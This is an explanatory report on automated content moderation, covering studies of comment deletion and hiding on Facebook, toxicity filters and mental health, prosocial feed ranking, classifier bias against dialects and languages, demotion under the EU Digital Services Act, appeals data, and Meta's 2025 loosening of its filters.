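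Filtering can also affect the people whose posts a platform hides or deletes. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies this effect using 412 million Facebook comments that US adults wrote between June and August 2022. The classifier enforced Facebook's rules on violence and incitement, so the study does not measure hate speech or toxicity.

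Facebook used two thresholds. If a comment scored above the lower one, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it scored above the higher one, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. If the author had already broken the rules once recently, Facebook also blocked them from posting for a day.

The researchers could not randomly decide which threats to delete. Instead, they compared comments that scored just below a threshold with comments that scored just above it. These comments are almost alike, but Facebook treated them differently. Crossing the threshold did not guarantee deletion, because user reports and other systems could change the outcome. The researchers therefore calculated

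effect of deletion = change in later violations at the threshold / change in the share of comments deleted.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of comments deleted rises from 20% just below the threshold to 70% just above it, while later violations fall from 0.30 to 0.25 per author. The estimated effect is −0.05 / 0.5 = −0.1, or 0.1 fewer later violations per deleted comment.

For authors with no recent violation, deleting a comment prevented about 0.12 further violations in the following week, counting any comment that Facebook hid or deleted as a violation. Authors whose comments scored just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations, so deletion cut the number roughly in half. Deletion also led authors to write 4.6 fewer comments that week, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks the researchers could no longer detect a drop in commenting, but the reduction in violations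 remained. Deletion seems to have discouraged people from breaking the rules without making them stop commenting.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. The estimate for the first week rules out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one from deletion.

Grüning and Katsaros argue that notice explains the difference, because Facebook warns people when it deletes their comments, but people whose comments it hides may never find out. This is plausible, since people can hardly respond to a penalty they don't know about. However, deletion also removes the comment for everyone and can lead to a suspension. And because Facebook deleted comments only at higher scores, the study measures the effects of deletion and hiding on different kinds of comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that hiding might have a stronger effect at another threshold.

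In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment prevented about 0.9 later violations by other people, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 1.5. The study found no clear effect in longer threads. Facebook did not tell these other people about the deletion, so the result is harder to explain by notice alone. The warning could still have affected them indirectly if the commenter left the argument and gave them less to respond to. Deletion also prevented replies from readers who had chosen to see all comments and would have found a hidden one.

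A platform could isolate the effect of notifying users by hiding similar comments at random and telling only half of the people who wrote them. Grüning and Katsaros list this kind of test as future work. Participants in the extension experiment wrote less toxic posts without being warned, which suggests that notifying users is not the only way to change their behaviour.

### Anxiety, depression and loneliness

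Hiding toxic posts may have a downside even when the classifier is right. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit with a similar browser extension. One wave took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign and another in mid-2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey after six weeks. People who received the filter were no more likely to drop out than the others.

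The researchers divided participants into four groups. For one group, the extension hid posts and comments with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.33. For another, it also hid text that Perspective rated highly for "alienation", meaning language that treats opponents as inferior or less than human. A control group saw everything. For the fourth group, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of hiding toxic posts from that of hiding posts in general.

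Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the two control groups saw and 0.05% of what the two filtered groups saw. Participants answered standard questionnaires about symptoms of anxiety and depression before and after the experiment. The table shows the effect of filtering, where positive numbers mean worse mental health.

| Measure after six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Combined index of symptoms | +0.15 standard deviations |
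| Anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21 | +0.7 points |
| Depression, on a scale from 0 to 27 | +1.0 point |
| Share with at least moderate symptoms on either scale | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 standard deviations |

An increase of 0.15 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile for symptoms. The 95% range runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, so it is clearer that symptoms increased than by how much. The effect was similar in both waves, and symptoms were still higher in a smaller survey after twelve weeks.

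Hiding random posts had no such effect. Compared with hiding nothing, it changed the symptom index by −0.08, with a 95% range of about −0.24 to +0.08. This rules out the possibility that hiding a random 8% of the feed does as much harm as the filter did. People in the filtered groups also did not report noticing more change in their social media than people in the control groups did.

The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts are part of users' social lives. A friend's furious post about an election is unpleasant, but reading it lets users learn what their friends care about and feel part of a shared argument. Hiding it may make them feel more alone. Of the possible causes the researchers measured, loneliness changed most clearly, while anger, fear of missing out and beliefs about discrimination barely changed.

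Differences between users fit this account. The effect on symptoms was 0.11 standard deviations larger for each one-standard-deviation increase in the share of the feed that came from ordinary people in the user's social circle rather than public figures and organisations. The effect was 0.17 for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for people who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than personal ties. It was 0.19 for Democrats, 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for independents. When a toxic political post clearly favoured one party, it was usually the user's own. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts supported the user's side, 11% supported the other side, and the rest were unclear.

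These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers could not randomly assign people friends or political views. The evidence on loneliness is also limited, since it comes from two answers from each of 171 people in the second wave. When the researchers added later answers from the first wave, the estimate fell to 0.21 but remained statistically significant.

The random-hiding group is also a problem for the explanation, because its members lost friends' posts too, apparently without becoming more anxious or depressed. The explanation works only if a friend's hostile posts matter more to the reader than the same number of ordinary ones. That is possible, since readers can learn more about what people care about from a quarrel than from a holiday photo, but the experiment did not test it directly.

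The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations. Hiding about 8% of what people saw on a desktop computer seems to have harmed them more than twice as much as leaving Facebook helped. Both results can be true if social media harms people in some ways and provides companionship in others, but an effect this large needs replication.

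The low threshold limits how far the result applies to platforms. In the survey experiment on curiosity, "You are very misguided" scored 0.28 on Perspective, not far below the threshold of 0.33. A filter this strict removes many mild insults that most platforms allow. The study cannot show whether hiding only the most hostile posts, or only hate speech, would also worsen mental health. Its participants used social media mainly on desktop computers, and the extension did not filter posts on their phones.

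The study also measured effects only on people reading the feed, not on the people attacked in the posts or on offline violence. The researchers do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest covering toxic posts with a warning, letting users choose their own thresholds, or filtering posts by friends less strictly than posts by public figures.

If the harm to readers is real, it also changes the threshold rule. That rule assumed that a correct decision costs nothing. Suppose that correctly hiding a post still costs the reader *h*, for example because the reader loses touch with an argument among friends. The platform should then hide the post only if

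*p* > *c*_wrong / (*c*_wrong + *c*_miss − *h*),

as long as *h* is smaller than *c*_miss. With *c*_wrong = 1 and *c*_miss = 4, the threshold is 0.2 when *h* is 0 and 0.25 when *h* is 1. A platform would then have reason to use a higher threshold for posts by friends than for posts by strangers. X already applies milder rules to accounts that the user follows, though for a different reason.

### Reordering the feed

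A ranking system can also reduce the influence of toxic posts by promoting better ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 desktop users in the United States. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from each platform, and a server reordered, removed or added posts before they appeared.

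| Ranker | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks, moral outrage and alienating language |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
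| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political or social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties, as judged by a language model |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interest the user from 95 credible outlets with varied political views |

The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five rankers, the polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties, each rated from 0 to 100, narrowed by about 1.5 points. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, compares this with a rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades.

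Only two rankers each had a statistically significant effect on its own. "Add News" reduced the polarization index by 0.044 standard deviations, and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced it by 0.042. The experiment was too small to show whether these two really did better than the other three.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The team does not know why. Participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Posts about the other party may be unpleasant to read even when they reduce hostility, or the rankers may have needed more testing with users before launch.

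The increase on X shows that a platform can make a feed less divisive without necessarily reducing the time users spend there. But it is weak evidence about hiding toxic posts, because only one of the five rankers targeted them. That ranker also promoted constructive posts, so its result reflects both changes. Comparing it with Uprank Bridging would isolate the effect of demoting toxic posts, but the experiment was too small for that.

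Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being. This does not contradict the mental health study, because four of the five rankers were not designed to remove hostility, and the fifth moved toxic posts down without hiding all of them.

### Why Nextdoor found no change

The filters on Nextdoor and in the extension experiment removed very different amounts of toxic content, so the lack of a clear change in behaviour on Nextdoor may not conflict with the experiment's results.

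| Study | Threshold | Share of content above the threshold without a filter | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension experiment, 2022 | 0.3 on Detoxify | 6.6% of posts and comments | 742 desktop users, mostly from Twitter advertisements |
| Mental health study, 2024–25 | 0.33 on Perspective | 7.75% of posts and comments | 664 desktop users, from advertisements and a survey panel |
| Nextdoor, 2023 | 0.70 on Perspective | 0.06% of posts and 0.24% of comments | 100,000 members who visited during a five-day period |

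About 0.13% of the posts and comments Nextdoor members saw counted as offensive, compared with 6.6% in the extension experiment, a share about 50 times higher. The difference in the number of items hidden is even larger because people saw far more content in the extension experiment. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube together offered participants roughly 300 posts and comments a day, so hiding 6.6% removed about 20 a day, or more than 800 over six weeks. The Nextdoor filter prevented about 0.25 views per member over 60 days.

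Suppose the effect on behaviour is proportional to the share of content hidden. On Facebook, the extension hid 4.9% of content and users spent 9% less time. The Nextdoor filter hid about 0.1% of content, so the expected reduction there is

9% × 0.1 / 4.9 ≈ 0.2%.

The 2023 trial could not have detected this, since even a 2.6% fall in visits would fit its results. The same applies to what people write. A 30% reduction in the toxicity of users' own posts on Facebook would scale to about 0.6% on Nextdoor, while the trial could have missed a drop of a third in offensive comments. This calculation assumes that behaviour responds in proportion, which it may not, but it shows that the results of Grüning and Katsaros and those of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could both be right.

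The thresholds account for part of the difference in dose. "Women are not as smart as men" scored 0.63 on Detoxify, so the extension would hide it, but a threshold of 0.70 on the same classifier would not. The stricter filters therefore removed milder insults and some politely worded prejudice that Nextdoor's setting might leave in place. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that their low threshold mattered less than they had expected, given how the scores above it were distributed, so thresholds are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

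The platforms also differ. Nextdoor members know their neighbours can identify them, which gives them a reason to be polite. On Twitter, strangers argue about politics in public, and in the extension experiment average toxicity was almost twice as high there as on Facebook. Nextdoor members may also visit for reasons that don't depend on how heated the comments are, such as finding a plumber or a lost cat.

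The two experiments also differed in whom they recruited. Participants in the extension experiment spent about 57 minutes a day on the three platforms, counting only computer use, and had agreed to install software that would change their feeds. The Nextdoor sample came from everyone who visited during the enrolment period, and its members averaged about 12 visits in 60 days. The Nextdoor sample therefore better represents ordinary members of that platform, while the extension experiment is more informative about heavy users who see a lot of toxic content.

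The findings on mental health do not conflict with Nextdoor's, because the Nextdoor trials measured members' activity but not their feelings. A filter could leave visits unchanged and still make some people lonelier or happier. To separate the effects of threshold, platform and type of user, a large platform could randomly assign its users to different thresholds, track their activity and survey them, which none of these experiments did.

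## Over-removal and who bears it

When a classifier flags a harmless post, the author loses readers, and some groups of authors lose far more than others. The evidence in this section concerns hate speech, except for one test of toxicity scores and the EU's figures on moderation and appeals, which cover posts of every kind.

### Errors, broad rules and contested posts

An author who complains of unfair filtering may have met any of three problems. A classifier error occurs when the classifier flags a post that the rules allow. An overbroad rule forbids harmless speech, so the platform can apply it correctly and still silence someone unfairly. A contested post is one that people disagree about even when they know the rule and the context. Strictly, over-removal means action against posts that the platform's own rules allow, so it covers only classifier errors.

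The same post can fall under any of these headings, depending on the rule and the details.

| Post | Classifier error | Overbroad rule | Contested post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gay man affectionately calls his friends by a reclaimed slur | The rules allow members of a group to reclaim slurs | The rules ban the word in every use | Nothing shows whether the author belongs to the group |
| Counter-speech repeats a hateful claim in order to rebut it | The rules allow rebuttals | The rules ban repeating the claim for any purpose | The rebuttal mocks the attacker's own religion |
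| A user quotes the slur that a stranger shouted on the tram | The rules allow quotation that condemns abuse | The rules ban spelling out the slur | The user quotes the slur without comment |
| A journalist reports a massacre and names the armed group responsible | The rules exempt news | The rules treat any mention of the group as support | The report reprints the group's propaganda at length |

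Overbroad rules do occur. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, cites a Facebook instruction telling moderators to treat the mere mention of certain terrorist organisations as propaganda. A moderator who took down a news report about a massacre because it mentioned one of them would be applying the rule correctly, and a classifier that applied the rule more accurately would take down more such reports.

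Classifier errors on reclaimed slurs are well documented. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes how HateCheck's developers used their collection of short test sentences to test two research models and two commercial services in 2021. All four labelled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, including sentences like "We fought hard for queer rights," and their accuracy on these sentences ranged from about 18% to 40%. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

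False positive rates are harder to interpret because part of any measured rate is disagreement with whoever labelled the data. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services and then reread 928 posts that a service had flagged but the test data labelled harmless. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of these posts hateful and another 9% to 17% unclear. When native speakers checked the French version of HateCheck, they labelled as hateful 55% of the sentences meant to resemble hate speech without being hateful.

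### How rare harms multiply mistakes

Because hate speech is rare, a small change in the false positive rate has a large effect on precision. Suppose users publish one million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are hateful. A classifier with 80% recall flags 8,000 of them. If it also has a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless posts. Its precision is

8,000 / (8,000 + 9,900) = 45%,

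so more than half of the flagged posts are harmless, although the classifier cleared 99 harmless posts in every 100. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag only 990 harmless posts, and precision would be 8,000 / 8,990, or 89%.

In general, if π is the share of posts that are hateful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate,

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

The table applies this formula to measured shares of hate speech, keeping recall at 80%. The low figures come from random samples of tweets. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. *NaijaHate* (2024) measured hate speech on Nigerian Twitter and also gives the figure for English test datasets.

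| Collection of posts | Share hateful | Precision if *f* is 1% | Precision if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hate speech test datasets | 31% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Tweets from India | 1.7% | 58% | 93% |
| Average across the *HateDay* samples | 0.7% | 36% | 85% |
| Tweets from Nigeria, in *NaijaHate* | 0.16% | 11% | 56% |

A developer who tests this classifier on an ordinary dataset will see a precision of 97%. With the same error rates on Nigerian tweets, about eight of every nine flagged posts would be harmless. To reach 80% precision at the average prevalence of hate speech in *HateDay*, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 700.

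Publicly available classifiers fall well short of that. Tonneau and colleagues scored them by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The mean was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The best model did not reach 50% on both precision and recall at the same threshold for any of the twelve samples. Some samples contained very few hateful tweets (31 from Kenya, for example), so the individual results are uncertain. The language models tested were small ones from 2024, and platforms may do better with their private models and data on users. Tonneau and colleagues note that platforms do not publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

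Insults cause many of the mistakes. Offensive tweets that attacked nobody for a protected trait were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. The complaint about the bus timetable is one example, and whether demoting it counts as over-removal depends on whether the platform also has a rule against insults. Other high-scoring tweets mentioned hate without expressing it, such as one that asked who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

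### Unequal errors across dialects, groups and languages

The classic evidence that classifiers make more mistakes about some authors than others concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Some of the bias came from the annotators who labelled the data. They called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that every classifier was biased against the dialect.

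Doubling a small error rate has a large effect on people who post often. If a classifier flags 1% of one author's harmless posts and 2% of another's, and each writes ten harmless posts a day, it will wrongly flag about three posts a month by the first author and six by the second.

More recent models still show the gap. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model. On average, it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These are average scores, not error rates. With a threshold of 0.7, a post whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.18 stays in the feed, while one whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 is removed from it. Ghimire therefore puts much of the blame on the apparently neutral threshold, which turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

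Commercial services both flag harmless text and miss hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of them in 2024. The table shows results on two of the four datasets, ToxiGen and HateXplain. Most of the hate in ToxiGen is implicit, meaning it contains no slurs or open insults, and much of the text is machine-generated. HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate.

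| Service | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

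A platform should expect much lower false positive rates than these on an ordinary feed, because the harmless posts in such datasets often share words with the hateful ones. The companies may also have changed their models since 2024.

The researchers measured how much the name of a group matters by comparing sentences that were identical except for that name. Replacing a term for the majority group with "gay" raised the score of a harmless sentence by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged up to 99% of the harmless sentences about some groups, including Jewish people.

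Because classifiers rely on group names, the same people can suffer both kinds of error. A classifier may flag a harmless sentence because it contains "gay" but miss an attack that refers to gay people indirectly. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services wrongly flagged posts about LGBTQ+ people and also missed implicit hate against them. The courteous post about keeping Muslim families out of town differs slightly because it names its target but contains no hostile words. In January 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed to reports that Meta's automated systems had heavily restricted LGBTQ+ content by mistake. It also credited Meta's earlier rules with protecting people from some hateful speech.

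The two errors can also come from the people who label the data. Sabadin and colleagues cite another study by Sap and colleagues, from 2022, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A model trained on their labels would wrongly flag Black authors and miss anti-Black language.

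Differences between languages can be even larger. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems, including three language models built for moderation, on HateCheck in eleven languages. The table shows results in four languages for the two larger moderation models, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: implicit hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implicit hate missed |
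|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models wrongly flag few Hindi sentences because they recognise so little of the Hindi text they are given, and Qwen3Guard misses most of the hate in it. A regulator who asked only for false positives would see Hindi speakers as getting the best treatment from both models. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more implicit hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

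A test that does not depend on the threshold confirms the problem. The researchers estimated how often each model scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. PolyGuard's rate was 87% in English but 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, although its developers had trained it on both languages. A larger version of Qwen3Guard averaged 81% across the other nine languages, compared with 65% for the smaller version, but was barely better in Arabic and Hindi.

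These tests deliberately use harmless sentences that resemble hate, and developers built the three language models to judge requests to chatbots, so the models would not flag 60% of an ordinary feed. Two of the three researchers also work for Tuteliq, a company that sells moderation tools. The comparison between languages is more informative than the absolute rates, because the test sentences were similar in every language.

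### Whether a mistaken demotion does less harm

Platforms often defend demotion as milder than removal. Leerssen quotes Eric Schmidt of Google, who said in 2017 that the company was not arguing for censorship and would "take it off the page, put it somewhere else". This defense is sound for a single post, since a mistaken demotion harms the author less than a mistaken removal.

But because demotion harms each post less than removal does, platforms have a reason to demote at a lower threshold, which catches more harmless posts. For example, using invented rates, a platform might remove posts only at a very strict threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It would wrongly remove 99 of the 990,000 harmless posts in the earlier example, and each would lose its whole audience. If it demoted posts at a looser threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly demote 9,900. If each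 of these lost half its audience, the total loss would equal that from removing 4,950 posts, or 50 times the loss from removal at the strict threshold. At these rates, demotion would do less total harm to harmless posts only if each demoted post lost under 1% of its audience.

The looser threshold also reduces the reach of a larger number of hateful posts, so a platform can still have good reason to choose it. The calculation shows only that a milder action on each post can do more harm overall.

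Secrecy adds to that harm. Grüning and Katsaros observe that platforms typically reduce a post's visibility without telling the author or the viewer. An author can log out or ask a friend to look to see whether a post has been removed, but has no such simple check for demotion. Authors who don't know about a mistake cannot appeal it, and a classifier that misclassifies posts in their dialect will do the same to their next one.

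Leerssen argues that, for these reasons, undisclosed demotion may restrict authors more than removal does. Platforms mainly demote posts that come close to breaking a rule. Informed people are most likely to disagree about these posts, so the hardest decisions get the least scrutiny. Disclosure can change this. Before 2018, YouTube creators usually could not tell which of their videos the platform had barred from earning advertising revenue. Once YouTube started showing each video's status, creators found decisions they considered inconsistent or discriminatory and protested.

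Notices could help spammers and people who post hate game the filter. But platforms can tell an author that a post has lost reach, and which rule it broke, without revealing the score or the threshold. Leerssen also suspects that platforms exaggerate the security risk because secrecy spares them bad publicity.

### What EU law requires when a platform demotes a post

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes the side of disclosure. Article 17 requires platforms to send the author a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a post, and the text of the article in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* lists "demoting content" among the restrictions. According to Leerssen, the statement has to cover:

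- the restriction
- the law or the term of service that the post allegedly broke
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automation
- whether the platform acted on someone's report
- how the author can challenge the decision

The author can complain to the platform under Article 20 and take the case to an independent dispute body under Article 21. Article 14 requires platforms to publish their moderation rules, including those on demotion, in clear language. The main exception to the duty to give reasons covers deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so it does not apply when a platform demotes a post as hate speech.

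Authors could still go without notice if a platform disputes that Article 17 applies. The article applies when a platform acts because a post is illegal or "incompatible with their terms and conditions". A platform might say that its terms allow borderline posts and that it merely chooses not to recommend them. But Article 14 requires the terms to set out such restrictions, so a post that falls under one is arguably incompatible with the terms.

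Demotion also needs a definition, since every ranked feed puts some posts below others. Leerssen proposes counting only adjustments that a platform makes after calculating how relevant a post is to a user. In the formula *s* × (1 − 0.5*p*), the factor in brackets would be a demotion, but a low relevance score *s* would not. This definition is workable, but a platform could feed the hate speech score directly into the model that produces *s*, and the post would then lose readers with no separate adjustment to report. Leerssen accepts that rules on individual demotions cannot cover every way a platform uses its power over ranking.

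Platforms' own rules matter far more in this system than national hate speech laws. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions across all kinds of content enforced platforms' terms of service.

### What the transparency database shows

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that Article 24(5) requires them to do so without undue delay, which gives outsiders records of individual decisions instead of totals every six months. Each record includes the type of restriction, the dates, and whether the platform used automation to find the post or to decide on it, so researchers can count automated demotions.

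According to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements of reasons in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examines 1.58 billion more from an eight-month period around the 2024 European elections.

But nobody can tell from the database how many automated demotions were mistaken. It must exclude personal data and does not contain the posts, so users of the database can't compare a decision with what the author wrote. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) finds that the format also does not record the claim made against a post separately from the rule and the restriction. A record can therefore show that a platform demoted the post reporting a slur on the tram under its hate speech rule without separately stating what the post allegedly did wrong.

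The categories on the form platforms use to report moderation decisions are another weakness. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares them with platforms' terms and finds that they overlap and often fit the terms poorly. It suggests that the form's design is partly why platforms file many decisions under a catch-all category. Counts of hate speech decisions therefore depend on how each platform fills in the form.

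Platforms also report their own moderation data. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), an earlier analysis of the election data, found no meaningful change in moderation around the vote, except that LinkedIn acted late against election misinformation. The records don't show whether the other platforms changed nothing or the database failed to capture what they did.

### Comparing the remedies

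The table uses the million-post example to roughly compare four ways to reduce wrongful action, and all the improvements in it are invented. The stricter threshold lowers recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. Human reviewers are right 90% of the time on both hateful and harmless posts. The extra context lets the model clear half of the harmless posts it would have flagged. Finally, 10% of affected authors appeal.

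| Remedy | Hateful posts acted on | Harmless posts acted on | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold | 6,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Human review of every flag | 7,200 | 990 | 17,900 |
| More context for the model | 8,000 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Appeals | 7,920 | 9,009 | 1,790 |

Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy, but the classifier then misses more hate speech. It also works only if harmless posts score lower than hateful ones. In the *HateDay* samples for English, Arabic and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones even among the highest-scoring tweets, so no threshold would have separated them. A higher threshold for one dialect would reduce wrongful flags for its speakers, but Sabadin and colleagues warn that it would also leave them less protected from abuse in that dialect.

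The best threshold also depends on the material. In the commercial audit, Perspective missed 75% of the implicit hate while flagging only 1% of the harmless sentences, which suggests its threshold was too high for that dataset. On the dataset of explicit hate, it flagged 42% of the harmless posts. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to publish advice on thresholds for particular uses, because most leave customers to guess.

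Human review preserves more recall but takes a great deal of labour. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public models would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. For English alone, 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take 5,100 reviewers if each could review 1,000 a day. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages. A platform can save work by sending reviewers only the posts that score close to the threshold, but it will then act automatically on the high-scoring insults and quotations that the model gets most badly wrong.

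Reviewers make errors too. They may defer to the classifier's score, and they may misread unfamiliar dialects as the annotators in the 2019 study did. Telling reviewers about the dialect is easy, and some evidence suggests it helps. Recruiting reviewers who speak the dialect would probably help more.

Giving classifiers more context could prevent many mistakes. Some of the highest-scoring tweets in *HateDay* were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the post they answered. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which information about the sender and the conversation improved accuracy.

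Giving a classifier information about the author is riskier than giving it information about the thread. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found that four language models changed some of their verdicts. A change may be right for a reclaimed slur, because the speaker's identity affects the meaning, but for most other posts it means the model treats people differently for saying the same thing. The platform would also have to collect or guess users' ethnicity or sexual orientation. A fair test would check that verdicts change for reclaimed slurs and stay the same elsewhere. Switching to a different model can also change the verdict. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites several studies in which language models disagreed markedly about the same content.

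Appeals correct only the mistakes that authors know about and choose to contest, so they have little effect in the table. Reversals are common among the cases that reach review. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals to platforms under the DSA, of which 30% succeeded. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blogger Maynard's tally of the largest platforms' own reports, puts the share at 39% for the second half of 2025, ranging from 10% on YouTube to 46% on TikTok among the big video services. These figures cover all kinds of content, and they are not error rates because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win.

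The *Transparency Report May 2026* from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, covers April 2025 to March 2026. The body disagreed with the platform in 35 of the 77 cases (45%) where it reviewed a post removed as hate speech. It also disagreed in 70% of the 1,433 cases where it reviewed a post that people had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Users chose which disputes to submit, so neither percentage describes moderation as a whole, but the platforms clearly made both kinds of mistake.

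Platforms lost 85% of the out-of-court disputes decided in late 2025, by Maynard's count, but such rates can include cases decided without a review of the content. At Appeals Centre Europe, platforms lost 88% of all cases. This includes the 72% of decisions that went to the user by default because the platform never supplied the content. When the centre could review the content, platforms lost 59% of cases.

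Appeals are also slow, taking the centre 65 days on average. By then most posts have stopped circulating, so an author who wins gets the post back without the audience it would have had. The centre's decisions do not bind the platform. The centre began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026.

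## What happened after Meta loosened its filters in 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its filters on Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also accidentally take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Because Meta publishes figures on both its moderation mistakes and how common violating posts are, the change is a rare, very large test of this trade-off. Meta changed its rules and its recommendations at the same time, however, so the effect of the looser filters is hard to isolate. The evidence concerns posts that may break Meta's rules, mainly on hate speech, bullying and violence, rather than toxicity in general.

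### What Meta changed

Four of the changes affect how Meta handles hate speech:

- **Rules.** Meta lifted restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. The rules now allow statements such as "immigrants are criminals" and "gay people are sinners", as Maguire (2026), in *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry*, reports from internal documents.
- **Automated enforcement.** Meta's systems now focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, including most hate speech, Meta relies more on users to report a post before it acts.
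- **Confidence.** Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases added further layers of review before removal.
- **Demotion.** Meta said it would end most demotions of posts that its systems merely suspected of breaking a rule, and require more confidence for the rest.

Meta also began recommending more political posts, which it had previously limited.

Meta's new hate speech rules apply worldwide. The main change it limited to the United States was replacing professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes on misleading posts. That change concerns false claims more than hate speech. Meta's first figures on reducing mistakes also cover only the United States. But the shift towards user reports extended beyond the United States, and Meta executive Benjamin Good defended it before Australia's Royal Commission on Antisemitism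 and Social Cohesion in July 2026. For teenagers, Meta said it would continue to hide bullying and some other harmful posts without waiting for a report.

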